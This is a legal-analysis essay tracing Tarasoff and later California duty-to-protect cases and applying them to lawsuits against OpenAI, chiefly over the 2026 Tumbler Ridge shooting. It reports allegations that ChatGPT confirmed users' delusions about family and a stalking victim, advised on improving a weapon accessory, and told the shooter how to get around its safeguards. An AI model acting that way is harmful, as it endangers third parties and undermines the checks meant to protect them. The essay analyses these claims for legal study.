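*Tarasoff and the Psychotherapist's Duty to Warn* (Daley, 1975) describes how Prosenjit Poddar, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, met Tatiana Tarasoff at folk dancing classes and fell in love with her. She did not feel the same way. Poddar became severely depressed, and after about six months he went to the university's hospital as an outpatient.

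In the summer of 1969, Prosenjit Poddar told his psychologist, Lawrence Moore, that he was going to kill a girl when she came home from Brazil. He did not name her, but she was easy to identify as Tatiana Tarasoff. Moore and two psychiatrists agreed that Poddar belonged in a mental hospital for observation, and Moore wrote to the campus police for help. Officers detained Poddar but thought he was rational, and they released him when he promised to stay away from Tarasoff. Moore's superior, Harvey Powelson, then asked the police to return the letter, ordered the destruction of Moore's notes and told staff to take no further steps to confine Poddar. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents. Poddar killed her on October 27.

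Her parents sued the therapists, the police and the university. These facts are their allegations, because the trial judge dismissed the suit before hearing any evidence. They alleged that the therapists had already called the police about a dangerous person, as people now ask chatbot companies to do, and that the police talked to him and left.

### The rulings of 1974 and 1976

The Supreme Court of California decided *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* twice. In its first decision, in 1974, it held that a therapist who determines, or should determine, that a warning is essential to avert danger must give one. It based this duty mainly on the therapists' relationship with their patient, Poddar, but also on their "bungled attempt" to confine him, which may have put him off further therapy and so made him more dangerous. According to Daley, the court held that the police also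 owed a warning because their intervention had increased the risk.

Psychiatrists were alarmed. The court reheard the case and in July 1976 replaced the duty to warn with a duty to use reasonable care to protect the intended victim. Depending on the case, that could mean warning the victim, notifying the police or taking other steps. The new ruling released the police from the suit and based the therapists' duty solely on their relationship with the patient.

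People still mistakenly call this the "duty to warn", partly because of the facts of the case. California law protected public employees from suits over a decision not to confine someone, so the failure to warn was the only claim the parents had left. The court allowed them to amend their complaint to pursue that claim, but it did not find that the therapists had been careless.

The ground the court abandoned fits chatbot companies rather well, because banning a user for talking about murder may make him angrier. A plaintiff could still argue that the ban was a negligent undertaking, but would have to show that it increased the danger.

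### How the court reached a duty

Justice Mathew Tobriner, who wrote both majority opinions, treated a legal duty as a policy conclusion that the law should make someone pay for a certain kind of harm. He went through the *Rowland* factors and called foreseeability the most important. But protecting Tatiana meant controlling another person's conduct or warning about it, and under the common law, a duty to do either also required a special relationship.

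Tatiana had never been the therapists' patient, but Tobriner held that their relationship with Poddar was enough to give them a duty to protect her. He had precedents. Courts had held doctors liable to people who caught a disease that the doctor had carelessly failed to diagnose in a patient. In 1967, a federal court went further and held the Veterans Administration liable for a killing by a mental patient. The agency had sent him to work on a farm without telling the farmer about his history, and he borrowed a car, drove to his wife's home and killed her.

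The American Psychiatric Association and other professional bodies objected that therapists cannot reliably predict violence and tend to overpredict it. Tobriner answered that a therapist needs only the ordinary skill of the profession, and that a wrong prediction is not in itself negligent. In this case the therapists had predicted correctly. He also reasoned that an unnecessary warning harms a patient much less than unnecessary confinement does, so a prediction too weak to justify confinement can still justify a warning. He called the risk of unnecessary warnings "a reasonable price to pay" for the lives that warnings might save.

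That comparison depends on the therapist warning the person at risk discreetly. It is less convincing when the warning brings the police to the patient's home.

The professional bodies also argued that patients would stop speaking openly. Tobriner pointed out that California's legislature had already lifted the privilege protecting therapy when disclosure was necessary to prevent danger, and in his best-known sentence he wrote, "The protective privilege ends where the public peril begins." He agreed that therapists should not routinely report threats, since patients carry out very few of them. He said a therapist should disclose only what is needed to avert the danger, and as privately as possible. He doubted that such disclosures would ruin therapy, because psychiatrists had predicted similar harm in a 1970 case about compelled disclosure and the court had seen no sign of it.

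### Two judges who disagreed

Justice Stanley Mosk agreed with the result only because the therapists had predicted that Poddar would kill. He wrote that holding therapists liable for dangers they should have predicted but did not would take the law into "the wonderland of clairvoyance", because he did not believe the profession had any reliable standard for predicting violence.

Mosk's disagreement with the majority matters more for AI companies than it did for therapists. His rule limits the duty to cases where the therapist actually predicted violence. Therapists have to listen to patients to treat them, so they have little chance to avoid knowing about a threat. But a company can run a chatbot without looking for threats, so under Mosk's rule it could escape the duty by switching off its classifiers. The majority's rule prevents this only if a court can say what a competent provider would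 have noticed, and chat monitoring has no established profession to set that standard.

Justice William Clark dissented outright, predicting that some potentially violent people would avoid therapy, that others would attend but not speak openly, and that disclosure would destroy the trust on which treatment depends. He argued that few of the many patients who make threats are dangerous, so therapists who feared lawsuits would protect themselves by warning too often or by committing patients who did not need it. He expected the duty to cause "a net increase in violence".

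He had limited evidence. In one survey, five out of seven people said they would be less likely to tell a psychiatrist everything without an assurance of confidentiality. He also cited 989 patients whom psychiatrists had judged too dangerous for ordinary mental hospitals. After a court decision forced their transfer to ordinary ones, only seven did or threatened anything serious enough to be sent back within a year. But most of the patients remained hospitalized, so the figure doesn't show how they would have behaved at home.

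### Identifiable victims

Four years later, in *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), the Supreme Court of California considered a threat against a victim nobody could identify in advance. A juvenile offender in county custody had said that, if released, he would kill a young child in his neighborhood. The county released him to his mother on temporary leave without telling her, the police or the neighbors about the threat. Within 24 hours he murdered a boy who lived a few doors away.

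The court ruled five to two that there was no duty to warn. An agency that released an offender might be liable for failing to warn a named or readily identifiable victim, or a group it could warn effectively, but the neighborhood's children were too large and vague a group. The majority feared that people would ignore warnings if they received one for every offender who had made a general threat. It also thought that telling the police would usually achieve little unless the law required them to act.

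Tobriner dissented from this reading of his own opinion. He argued that the defendant must take a reasonable precaution even when no one can identify the victim, though this affects which precaution is reasonable. The county could have warned the mother, who might then have kept her son away from small children.

*Thompson* is a serious obstacle for people who sue a chatbot company over a mass shooting. A user who threatens "people at school" has usually not identified a victim as specifically as the majority required. The plaintiffs can reply that the court was protecting California's parole and probation programs, which exist to release people who may reoffend, and that no comparable public policy calls for leaving a violent chatbot user alone. They can also argue that a school is easier to warn than a neighborhood.

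### Suicide and counselors who are not therapists

Families suing over suicides face a different limit. The Supreme Court of California's *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988) concerned Kenneth Nally, a 24-year-old who had sought help from pastors at a large Protestant church. While he was in the hospital after a suicide attempt, he told two of them that he was sorry he had survived. They told no one, assuming that the staff knew how he felt. He killed himself a few weeks later.

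The court held that pastors and other counselors without a therapist's license had no duty to refer him to a psychiatrist. It reasoned that they had no control over his surroundings, that several doctors had already seen him, and that a duty to refer might stifle volunteer counseling and deter people from seeking it. It also approved a lower court's decision in *Bellah v. Greenson* (1978), which refused to extend *Tarasoff* to patients who threaten only themselves. A psychiatrist who treats a suicidal patient badly may be liable for malpractice, but *Tarasoff* does not require him to warn the patient's family.

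If even a psychiatrist has no such duty, it is hard for parents to argue that a court should impose one on OpenAI. Their argument is stronger when the user is a minor, since Nally was an adult and a company can find out that a user is 15. They can also point out that the court in Nally left open the liability of counselors who present themselves as professionals, and that it was partly protecting free help, whereas ChatGPT is a commercial product.

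Justice Marcus Kaufman thought the pastors did have a duty to recognize their limits and advise Nally to get medical care, because they had claimed to be competent to deal with severe depression and had counseled him for it. He still voted for the church because he thought it had met this duty. A chatbot company could also meet it fairly easily. OpenAI's claim that ChatGPT directed Adam Raine to seek help more than 100 times would be a strong defense under Kaufman's test, but a weak one under a rule requiring the company to tell his parents.

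### Universities

*The California Supreme Court Holds That Colleges Have a Special Relationship* recounts another lawsuit against the University of California, brought by Katherine Rosen. On October 8, 2009, her classmate Damon Thompson stabbed her in a chemistry laboratory at UCLA. The university had known about his delusions and had tried to get him treatment.

In 2015, California's Court of Appeal ruled that the university owed her no duty. Goldberg and Zipursky (2015), in *Missing the Mark on Duty, Again. Regents v. Superior Court*, objected that the real issue was breach, meaning whether the university had been careless, and that a jury should decide it. In March 2018, the Supreme Court of California reversed the ruling in *The Regents of the University of California v. Superior Court*, holding that universities must use reasonable care to protect students from foreseeable violence during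 curricular activities. When the case returned to the Court of Appeal, that court let the suit continue against all but one of the defendants (*Regents of the Univ. of Cal. v. Superior Court*, 2018).

The decision is of limited help to plaintiffs suing chatbot companies, because Rosen was the university's own student and was in a classroom that it ran. The closest counterpart for a chatbot company is a duty to its users, which may help the family of a suicidal user but does not help a stranger whom a user attacks.

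### State laws

California's legislature codified the therapist's duty in 1985 and limited liability to cases in which a patient has communicated a serious threat of physical violence against a reasonably identifiable victim. This brings the law closer to Mosk's position, because a therapist is no longer liable for missing a danger that the patient never voiced. A therapist can satisfy the duty by making reasonable efforts to notify both the victim and the police. In 2013, as Lior explains, legislators changed the wording of the duty from "warn and protect" to "protect".

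By her count, 29 states impose a duty to warn or protect. Another 17 allow therapists to disclose a threat but do not require it, and four recognize no duty in any form. If the Stored Communications Act covers chatbots, its emergency exception puts their providers in much the same position as therapists in those 17 states.

### Did the laws make people safer?

The variation among states allows a test of Clark's forecast. Edwards (2014), in *Doing Their Duty*, compared homicide rates across states that adopted different rules at different times. The method is a fixed-effects regression, which in simplified form is

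log(homicide rate) = state effect + year effect + β × (mandatory law in force) + other factors.

The state effect accounts for lasting differences, such as one state always being more violent than another, and the year effect accounts for changes that hit the whole country at once. β then measures whether homicide rose in states after they adopted a mandatory duty, relative to states that had not. In the dissertation version, *Adverse Consequences of Tort and Statutory Law*, Edwards (2011) estimated that mandatory laws increased homicides by 5%. Like Clark, he attributes the increase to some patients avoiding treatment that would have prevented violence. He reported that the result held when he repeated the analysis with killings by people who were not strangers to the victim, with manslaughter, and with the dates of lower-court rulings.

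A 5% rise in all homicides is a surprisingly large effect for a rule about therapists. Suppose people whom therapy could reach commit one killing in ten. For the total to rise by 5%, killings by that group would have to rise by half, even though many patients have never heard of the law. The design also cannot rule out other causes, because drugs, policing and gun ownership changed at different speeds in different states over these decades, and a change that coincided with a new law would look like an effect of it. Legislators may also have acted because violence was already rising. Econometricians have since shown that this kind of regression can mislead when states adopt a law at different times, because it uses early adopters as a comparison group for later ones.

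The estimate also seems to have fallen over time. *Tarasoff Duty to Warn Increases Homicide Rate by 9%, after Enactment* (2010), a blog post critical of the ruling, cited a figure of 9% from a January 2010 draft, nearly twice the later one. None of this shows that Clark was wrong. Edwards's result is a reason to doubt that mandatory warnings save many lives on balance, but it is weak evidence that they lead to more deaths.

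Therapists also may fail to do what the law requires. *Management of Threats of Violence Under California's Duty-to-Protect Statute* (1998) examined patients whose threats had led clinicians to notify someone, and found that clinicians rarely fulfilled the duty in the way the statute specified. The patients most often threatened members of their own families. Of the patients, 51% had been arrested before, and 14% were arrested afterward. The study had no comparison group of unreported patients, so the lower arrest rate afterward could mean that the notifications worked, that hospital treatment worked (52% of the patients went through civil commitment) or that most of the patients were never going to hurt anyone.

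The finding about families is a problem for chatbot companies that plan to alert a relative. The relative may be the person in danger, in which case the alert is the warning that *Tarasoff* called for. But the relative would not learn of the danger from an alert vague enough to protect the user's privacy.

### Lior's proposal for AI companies

Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, takes from *Tarasoff* the principle that those with special knowledge of a danger and a particular responsibility for the person who poses it should have to act. In April 2026, she proposed a deliberately narrow duty that would cover conversations a company's own software had flagged as potentially dangerous. The company would have to respond reasonably, perhaps by restricting the account or, in extreme circumstances, alerting the authorities or an emergency contact. She considers the Tumbler Ridge shooting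 a relatively straightforward case because OpenAI's software had flagged the user's conversations and employees had reviewed them.

She expects that companies with such a duty would make everything else inaccessible, to reassure users who care about privacy. The duty would also let courts avoid some of the argument over whether a chatbot is a product, because they could apply ordinary negligence law and ask whether the company responded sensibly to what it knew.

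Lior thinks the duty suits software companies better than it suits therapists in one respect. Professional ethics and legal privilege bind therapists to secrecy, while AI companies have much weaker confidentiality obligations for the duty to override. Lior is right about the law, but Clark was worried about behavior. People hold back because of what they expect to happen to their words, and many users confide in a chatbot without knowing that the law protects them less than it protects a patient.

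Holding back from a chatbot may not do as much damage. A violent man who gives up therapy loses treatment that might have restrained him. If he gives up ChatGPT, he may lose something that was calming him or something that was helping him do harm, depending on how the chatbot had been answering him. So even if Edwards's estimate is right for therapists, we can infer little from it about the effect of a similar duty on AI companies.

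Lior herself raises the main objections, starting with scale. A therapist sees a limited number of patients and knows them, while a large provider has millions of users, many of whom use violent language without meaning it. The majority in *Thompson* worried about overwhelming the public with warnings, and a legal duty could similarly overwhelm the police. Lior also warns that a broad duty could push companies into surveillance that governments might exploit.

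Under *Tarasoff*, courts also judge a therapist against other members of the profession, who at least have a shared education and a literature on assessing risk. Content reviewers have neither, and even trained therapists predict violence badly. Without a professional standard, a court may judge the company against its own written policy, which would give the company a reason to keep that policy vague.

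The duty also requires someone to protect. Poddar's target was readily identifiable, but a user who writes about violence in general may have no particular victim in mind. Lior notes that later courts have split, with some asking whether the harm was foreseeable and others requiring a closer link to a particular victim. A duty to notify the police is more workable for chatbots because it does not require a named victim, but that also makes it closer to Tobriner's dissent in *Thompson* than to California law. Lior also sees reason to extend the duty to self-harm, although *Bellah* and *Nally* rejected that extension even for people much closer to the person at risk.

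Finally, a chatbot company does not treat its users, and OpenAI has argued this in court. A therapist also has more ways to respond before warning anyone, such as seeing the patient more often, changing the medication or arranging a voluntary hospital stay. A company has few options between showing a helpline number and calling the police, so a duty to act is more likely to end in a police visit.

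In another respect, though, the company may deserve less protection than the therapist. Daley pointed out that merely hearing a patient's threat does not endanger the victim. But a chatbot also answers, and if its answers encouraged the user, the victim's family can rely on the reasoning in *Garcia* instead. *Tarasoff* matters most when the chatbot said nothing harmful but the company knew what the user was planning.

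Lior concedes that an overbroad duty could give companies more reason to avoid monitoring, but she expects courts to reject wilful blindness now that it is common knowledge that chatbot conversations can precede serious harm. Courts will find it easier to do so as monitoring spreads, because judges often look to common industry practice when deciding what reasonable care requires. OpenAI's published account of its classifiers and reviewers could then become evidence against a smaller company that has neither.

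## The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits: a threat flagged but not reported

On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. She then went to the local secondary school, where she killed five students and an educational assistant before killing herself. Eight months earlier, OpenAI employees had read some of her conversations with ChatGPT and discussed whether to call the police. The company banned her account but did not report her.

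Survivors, victims' families, the school district and the government of British Columbia have since brought 41 lawsuits against OpenAI and Sam Altman in California (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*). OpenAI can argue in *Raine* that only its software had detected the danger, but in the Tumbler Ridge case people had read the messages. The suits therefore test whether a company that knows about a possible attack has to report it.

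### From the first flag to the shooting

In a letter to Evan Solomon, Canada's minister of artificial intelligence, OpenAI's vice president of global policy described how the company handled Van Rootselaar's account in June 2025 (O'Leary, 2026). According to the letter, an automated system detected the account, and human reviewers then considered whether she had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to refer her to the police. OpenAI banned the account for breaking the rules but did not refer her because it had not found "credible and imminent planning", its threshold for referral at the time.

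The plaintiffs say some employees wanted to go further. One suit, filed for Maya Gebala, a 12-year-old who survived with catastrophic injuries, alleges that the software flagged the account for "gun violence activity and planning". *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports the plaintiffs' allegation that OpenAI's investigations team saw a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). It is unclear how many employees wanted to call the police. The figure is about twelve in the April complaint, while McIntyre reports a claim about two reviewers.

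Both accounts could be true. A reviewer may believe that someone is dangerous without finding signs of when or where she will act, and OpenAI's threshold required the planning to be imminent as well as credible. O'Leary came close to conceding that this was a weakness when she wrote that OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible because a user may not discuss "the target, means, and timing" of an attack with ChatGPT.

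After the ban, Van Rootselaar opened a second ChatGPT account, and OpenAI's system for catching banned users who return failed to connect it to her. The company found the account only after her name became public, and then gave it to the police. Other companies also had relevant information. Lawfare cites a New York Times investigation that found she had posted on social media about mental health problems, substance abuse, weapons and online violence.

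To win, the plaintiffs must also show that a call to the police in June 2025 would probably have helped to prevent the attack the following February. The police would have received a report about a teenager who had written about shooting people but, as far as the public record shows, had not yet hurt anyone. They could have visited her home, and Canadian law lets them ask a judge for permission to seize weapons from someone who cannot safely have them. It is hard to say whether either step would have prevented an attack eight months later. A jury could reasonably find that it would, but that is much less certain than if OpenAI had read the messages the night before the attack.

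### The ministers' meeting and OpenAI's letter

Solomon and three other Canadian ministers met OpenAI on February 24, two weeks after the shooting. O'Leary sent her letter two days later. In it, OpenAI promised to:

- set up a direct point of contact with Canadian police for referrals;
- keep strengthening its referral criteria, together with the government and outside experts;
- direct users in distress to help in their own region;
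- get better at detecting banned users who open new accounts, starting with the most dangerous;
- periodically review the thresholds at which its software flags possible violence.

Government pressure caused at least one of these changes, since O'Leary wrote that the ministers had asked for the point of contact. The first California suits over the shooting came about two months later, but OpenAI must have already expected to be sued.

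Work on the looser referral criteria, by contrast, began well before the shooting. Sixteen days after it, O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had started working on them with mental health, behavioral and law enforcement experts "several months ago". That work most likely began in the second half of 2025, when the Raines sued and newspapers reported that a Connecticut man, Stein-Erik Soelberg, had killed his mother after long conversations with ChatGPT. The shooting seems to have led OpenAI to disclose the new criteria, and perhaps to refine them.

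The timing could also hurt OpenAI in court. O'Leary wrote that under the new criteria, the company would have reported the account it banned in June. Federal courts do not let plaintiffs prove negligence by citing a safety improvement made after the injury, because that would discourage defendants from making improvements. The rule does not cover improvements made before the injury. If OpenAI loosened its criteria in the fall of 2025, the plaintiffs may be able to tell a jury that it had already recognized its old threshold was too strict. They could then ask why it did not review the violent accounts it had banned but not reported, since O'Leary did not mention any such review.

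The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) quotes a letter Altman sent to the town in the spring, saying he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police to the banned account. The apology does not prove negligence, since people also regret decisions that were reasonable when they made them. But together with O'Leary's letter, it weakens the argument that a duty to report would burden OpenAI heavily, since the company has said it would now make this kind of report voluntarily.

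### The suits and the dispute over who decided

Seven families sued in April, at about the time OpenAI published its April 28 statement on monitoring. On September 2, people who had been at the school, including students, teachers and a principal, filed 30 more complaints.

British Columbia sued OpenAI on September 21. The province wants damages for the cost of recovery, including a replacement school and mental health care, and a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026). The damages may be hard to win because American courts often refuse to let governments recover the ordinary cost of public services from a wrongdoer. The order matters more for privacy because, if the province wins it, a judge in San Francisco will decide when OpenAI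 must tell the police what its users write, and users have no lawyer in the case.

The September plaintiffs added an allegation that the investigators' recommendation went to OpenAI's global affairs team, which handles public relations and politics under Chris Lehane, and that Lehane or someone below him rejected it with Altman's approval. They plead this "on information and belief", meaning that they do not yet claim to have direct proof. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told NPR in a statement that it was "absolutely false" that Lehane had been involved. Kwon said that the investigators and the legal department report to him, and that public relations plays no part in their decisions.

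The dispute over Lehane matters partly because punitive damages against a corporation depend on what its senior people did or approved. A reviewer's mistaken judgment would normally not be enough. The dispute also affects whether a jury would see the company's silence as an attempt to balance users' privacy against another public interest or as an attempt to avoid bad publicity.

The plaintiffs also allege that OpenAI's leaders feared setting a precedent for reporting users. Once a company has reported one user for violent talk, people will expect it to report similar users, and plaintiffs will cite the first report as evidence of what a careful company does. An executive might fear this because of the expense and the lawsuits, or out of concern for privacy, since many of those later users would be harmless. The leaders' fear, if they had it, therefore doesn't show whether their motive was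 good or bad. Internal messages from June 2025 could show which concern prevailed, if the suits survive long enough for OpenAI to have to hand them over.

### How the plaintiffs can argue that OpenAI had a duty

The plaintiffs mainly argue that OpenAI knew of the danger, because its own staff had read the conversations and thought the threat was real. This argument is powerful in front of a jury, but knowledge alone does not create a duty in American law. A passer-by who knows that a stranger is drowning has no duty to rescue him. Knowledge makes harm more foreseeable and silence more blameworthy, which matters under the *Rowland* factors. But under *Brown* those factors cannot create a duty by themselves, so the plaintiffs need to show something more than knowledge.

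The plaintiffs could also argue that OpenAI had a special relationship with Van Rootselaar. Mark Stacey, whose wife was killed at the school, argued in an October 29 filing that OpenAI had a duty like the therapist's in *Tarasoff*, because ChatGPT played a therapist-like role for some users, including Van Rootselaar. The argument is more plausible for a user who confided in ChatGPT for months than for one who used it for homework. Stacey would still have to address *Thompson*, in which the county had no duty to warn anyone about a threat against unnamed neighborhood children. It would help him a great deal if the chats mention the school or people in it.

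The plaintiffs could also claim negligent undertaking. OpenAI had chosen to search for violent users, have employees read what the software found and refer some cases to the police, so the plaintiffs can argue that it took on the job of protecting the public and did it carelessly. The fifth element in *Paz* would be hard for them to prove. OpenAI's review did not make Van Rootselaar more dangerous unless the ban angered her or taught her to hide her intentions. Probably no one in Tumbler Ridge took fewer precautions because they were relying on OpenAI, either. The company did not say publicly that it might refer threats to the police until August 2025, after the ban, and few parents or teachers would have planned around that statement.

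The claim that the product was defective avoids most of these problems. If ChatGPT's replies made Van Rootselaar more determined or more capable, OpenAI was not a bystander, and the ordinary duty to take care in one's own activities applies. The magazine Mother Jones reported in the fall, partly from unnamed sources, that ChatGPT had praised a weapon accessory she had made, advised her on improving it and told her how to get around its safeguards. The plaintiffs also argue that an update to ChatGPT in the fall of 2025 made it easier for her to get violent content. This claim depends mainly on what ChatGPT wrote and less on the employees' debate in June.

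A remedy for the design claim could also intrude less on users' privacy than more reporting would, because OpenAI can make ChatGPT refuse more often without any employee reading conversations. To report more users, it would have to read more conversations.

Finally, the plaintiffs make the ambitious claim that OpenAI aided and abetted the shooting. Under California law, aiding and abetting generally requires knowing about the specific wrong and giving substantial help or encouragement. The employees who read the chats in June banned her rather than helping her. The software may have helped her in later conversations, but OpenAI says it did not know about the second account. The plaintiffs would have to combine the employees' knowledge with the software's assistance, and it is unclear whether a court would allow that.

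### OpenAI's motions to dismiss

OpenAI first tried to move the cases to Canada, arguing in September that British Columbia courts were better placed to judge questions about local policing, mental health treatment, gun regulation and schools, as Weichel (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*. The individual plaintiffs replied on November 5 that nearly everyone who had reviewed the account worked in California. They also argued that British Columbia's wrongful death rules could allow some families to recover little more than funeral costs.

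This dispute could determine how much pressure the suits put on OpenAI. Most of the dead were children, and a legal system that compensates mainly for lost financial support awards very little for a child's death. If victims outside the United States had to sue at home, OpenAI would have less financial reason to report a dangerous user in Tumbler Ridge than one in Texas.

On November 18, OpenAI asked the federal judge, Jacqueline Scott Corley, to dismiss all 41 suits. It had blacked out parts of the motion, which became public on December 7. *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes the motion. OpenAI's main arguments address different parts of the plaintiffs' case.

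OpenAI argues that no law required it to tell the police about Van Rootselaar's conversations or her crimes. This is its strongest argument, because it rests on the general rule that people have no duty to rescue others. The argument applies best to June 2025, when employees read her messages and did nothing to make her more dangerous, and less well to the conversations on her second account, in which ChatGPT was still answering her.

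OpenAI denies that it had a therapist's special duty to warn. It points out that neither the company nor ChatGPT is a "licensed psychotherapist" under California law. *Nally*, the case about the church counselors, supports OpenAI's position.

If OpenAI is not a therapist, however, it cannot claim the protection of California's 1985 statute, which limits therapists' liability to threats that a patient has voiced. If the plaintiffs can establish a duty on some other basis, OpenAI could be liable for missing a danger that a psychiatrist could have missed without liability.

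OpenAI argues that the First Amendment protects "conversations with AI chatbots" as it protects books and video games. This argument addresses the design and aiding claims, which depend on what ChatGPT wrote. It does little against the claim that OpenAI should have called the police, because that claim would be the same if ChatGPT had never replied. Judge Conway left a similar question open in *Garcia*. A book gives every reader the same text and cannot respond to one who announces a plan to kill someone, so a court could protect most of what chatbots write and still refuse to protect replies that help with a crime.

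OpenAI accuses the plaintiffs of quoting selectively from Van Rootselaar's conversations with ChatGPT. It says that ChatGPT refused her requests more than 1,800 times and suggested more than 500 times that she seek professional help. It also disputes the claim about the fall update. OpenAI says that after several safety messages in a row, she complained that she disliked the new version and said she would use a different AI tool, and that her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90%.

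These numbers make it hard to portray ChatGPT as a willing accomplice. They may also help the plaintiffs, much as the 100 referrals to crisis resources may help the Raines. If a large share of the refusals came from the second account, the plaintiffs can ask why they did not lead to another human review. If most came before the ban, the decision in June looks more questionable. The total also doesn't measure how harmful the exceptions were, and one useful answer about a weapon may matter more than hundreds of refusals.

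The counts may matter little at this stage because Corley has to take the facts in the complaint as true. She may look at a document that the complaint quotes at length, but she is not supposed to use it to settle a factual dispute in the defendant's favor.

The fall in Van Rootselaar's use may matter for policy because, if OpenAI's account is right, a stricter chatbot drove a dangerous user away and OpenAI lost its chance to notice what she did next. Nobody has shown which other tool she used, if any, or whether the company behind it monitored its users. Suits against OpenAI alone can make ChatGPT safer while pushing some dangerous users to a provider that families are less likely to sue.

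Corley has yet to rule on the motion. *Judge Orders OpenAI to Release Tumbler Ridge Shooter's ChatGPT Logs* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs planned to file amended complaints on December 8, quoting the chats at length. An amended complaint normally replaces the old one, so OpenAI may have to revise its motion or file a new one before the judge decides whether the company owed a duty.

### Judge Corley's ruling on the chats

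OpenAI had tried to keep Van Rootselaar's conversations secret. *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (Weichel, 2026) reports that when British Columbia sued, its attorney general, Niki Sharma, said the company had refused to share them with her government. OpenAI also asked the judge to seal the parts of the complaints that quoted the conversations.

Corley refused on December 3. American court records are open by default, and a party that wants to seal them has to give specific, compelling reasons that outweigh the public's interest in access. She found that OpenAI had not done so. She called a "blanket" request "particularly inappropriate" because the press had already published many of the exchanges. She ordered the release of the quoted material on December 8, with narrow redactions that included advice on weapons and explosives. The parties have 14 days from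 the ruling to make specific proposals about what else in the full logs should stay sealed.

She rejected OpenAI's reasons in turn:

- **The police investigation.** The RCMP had not asked the court to seal anything.
- **Canadian privacy law.** OpenAI had made only a "vague reference" to British Columbia's law, and nobody in the province had claimed a privacy interest in more than a month. The provincial government opposed sealing.
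- **The Stored Communications Act.** OpenAI had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT. According to IT之家, Corley added that OpenAI had not shown that it lacked the power to consent to disclosure itself.

The Act allows disclosure if the sender or the intended recipient consents. An email provider is neither, so it cannot give that consent itself. But a ChatGPT user writes to a program that OpenAI runs, so OpenAI could be the intended recipient. In that case the Act would hardly restrict OpenAI, because the company could consent to its own disclosures.

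Corley held only that OpenAI had failed to prove in this dispute that the Act covers chatbots, and another judge could reach a different result after fuller argument. If courts adopt the view that the Act does not apply, any chatbot provider could send a user's chats to a parent or the police without needing an exception. But it would also lose one of its better arguments for refusing when the police ask for chats informally.

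The ruling does not help OpenAI explain why it made no report in June 2025. The Act did not prevent a report if it did not apply, and if it did, OpenAI could have invoked the emergency exception. However, OpenAI had found that the planning was not imminent, which would have made it harder to argue that disclosure could not wait. A threshold that required imminence therefore made some legal sense if OpenAI thought the Act covered its users, though O'Leary did not give this as the reason.

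Corley also refused the plaintiffs' request to redact possible sexual content involving a minor. She wrote that a central issue was how ChatGPT had responded to someone who "identified herself as a minor struggling with mental health issues". This suggests she considers the chatbot's replies important to the case, as well as OpenAI's failure to call the police. The remark doesn't support any further conclusion, because she was deciding what the public could see.

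### Four cases and what OpenAI allegedly knew

OpenAI faces suits over several other attacks, and what it allegedly knew differs widely between them.

In the stalking case, a woman suing as Jane Doe says that ChatGPT fed her stalker's delusions. She herself sent OpenAI a notice of abuse, which the company acknowledged was "extremely serious and troubling", according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*. She alleges that OpenAI neither followed up nor restricted his account. Police later arrested him, and prosecutors charged him with four felonies involving bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon.

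Doe already knew that she was in danger, so a duty to warn her would not have helped. She wanted OpenAI to stop serving him. Besides negligence, she claims defective design and failure to warn. Her lawyers argue in the complaint, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), that GPT-4o "prioritized engagement over safety" and lacked safeguards that would have made it reject false premises. A court could therefore rule for her without deciding when a company has to call the police.

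The Soelberg suits depend even more on what ChatGPT said. Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025. According to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, ChatGPT had allegedly told him that his friends were trying to kill him and that his mother was spying on him and had tried to kill him too. His mother's estate sued in state court through First County Bank, and that case is now part of Proceeding No. 5431. His own estate sued in federal court. Kang (2026) reported in *OpenAI Wants 'Parallel' ChatGPT Murder-Suicide Suit Tossed* that OpenAI asked the federal judge to dismiss the second suit because it largely duplicated the first.

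Judge Richard Seeborg declined to dismiss or pause the lawsuit. He accepted that the two cases overlap but accused OpenAI of "repeatedly misstat[ing] the law", according to Courthouse News. He ruled only on whether both courts could proceed at once. Neither estate needs to prove that an employee read Soelberg's messages, because their basic claim is that OpenAI sold a product that confirmed his delusions about his mother.

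In the Florida State University case, OpenAI has asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss Vandana Joshi's suit, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman was planning and had no duty to warn that could have prevented the shooting, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Joshi argues that OpenAI should have built a product that would bring conversations like the gunman's to a human's attention.

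If courts did impose a duty to protect third parties, it might cover only dangers a company actually knew about, or also dangers a careful company would have discovered. The table shows how the four cases would probably fare under each version.

| Case | What OpenAI allegedly knew | Duty based on actual knowledge | Duty to discover danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumbler Ridge | Employees read the chats in June 2025 and some saw a credible threat | Likely applies to the first account, but not clearly to the second | Likely applies to both accounts |
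| Stalking | The victim complained and OpenAI replied | Likely applies | Applies |
| Soelberg | The suits focus on ChatGPT's replies | Applies only if evidence emerges that staff knew | May apply, if monitoring would have revealed the danger to his mother |
| Florida State University | Nothing that revealed the plan, according to OpenAI | Probably does not apply | Depends on what the chats revealed |

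The columns differ mainly because of what OpenAI knew, not how dangerous the users were or how badly ChatGPT behaved. Under a rule based on actual knowledge, OpenAI would face its greatest risk in Tumbler Ridge because its monitoring worked well enough to bring the conversations to people's attention. Its risk would be lower in Florida, where it says it had noticed nothing, and a provider that never looks at users' chats would face even less risk.

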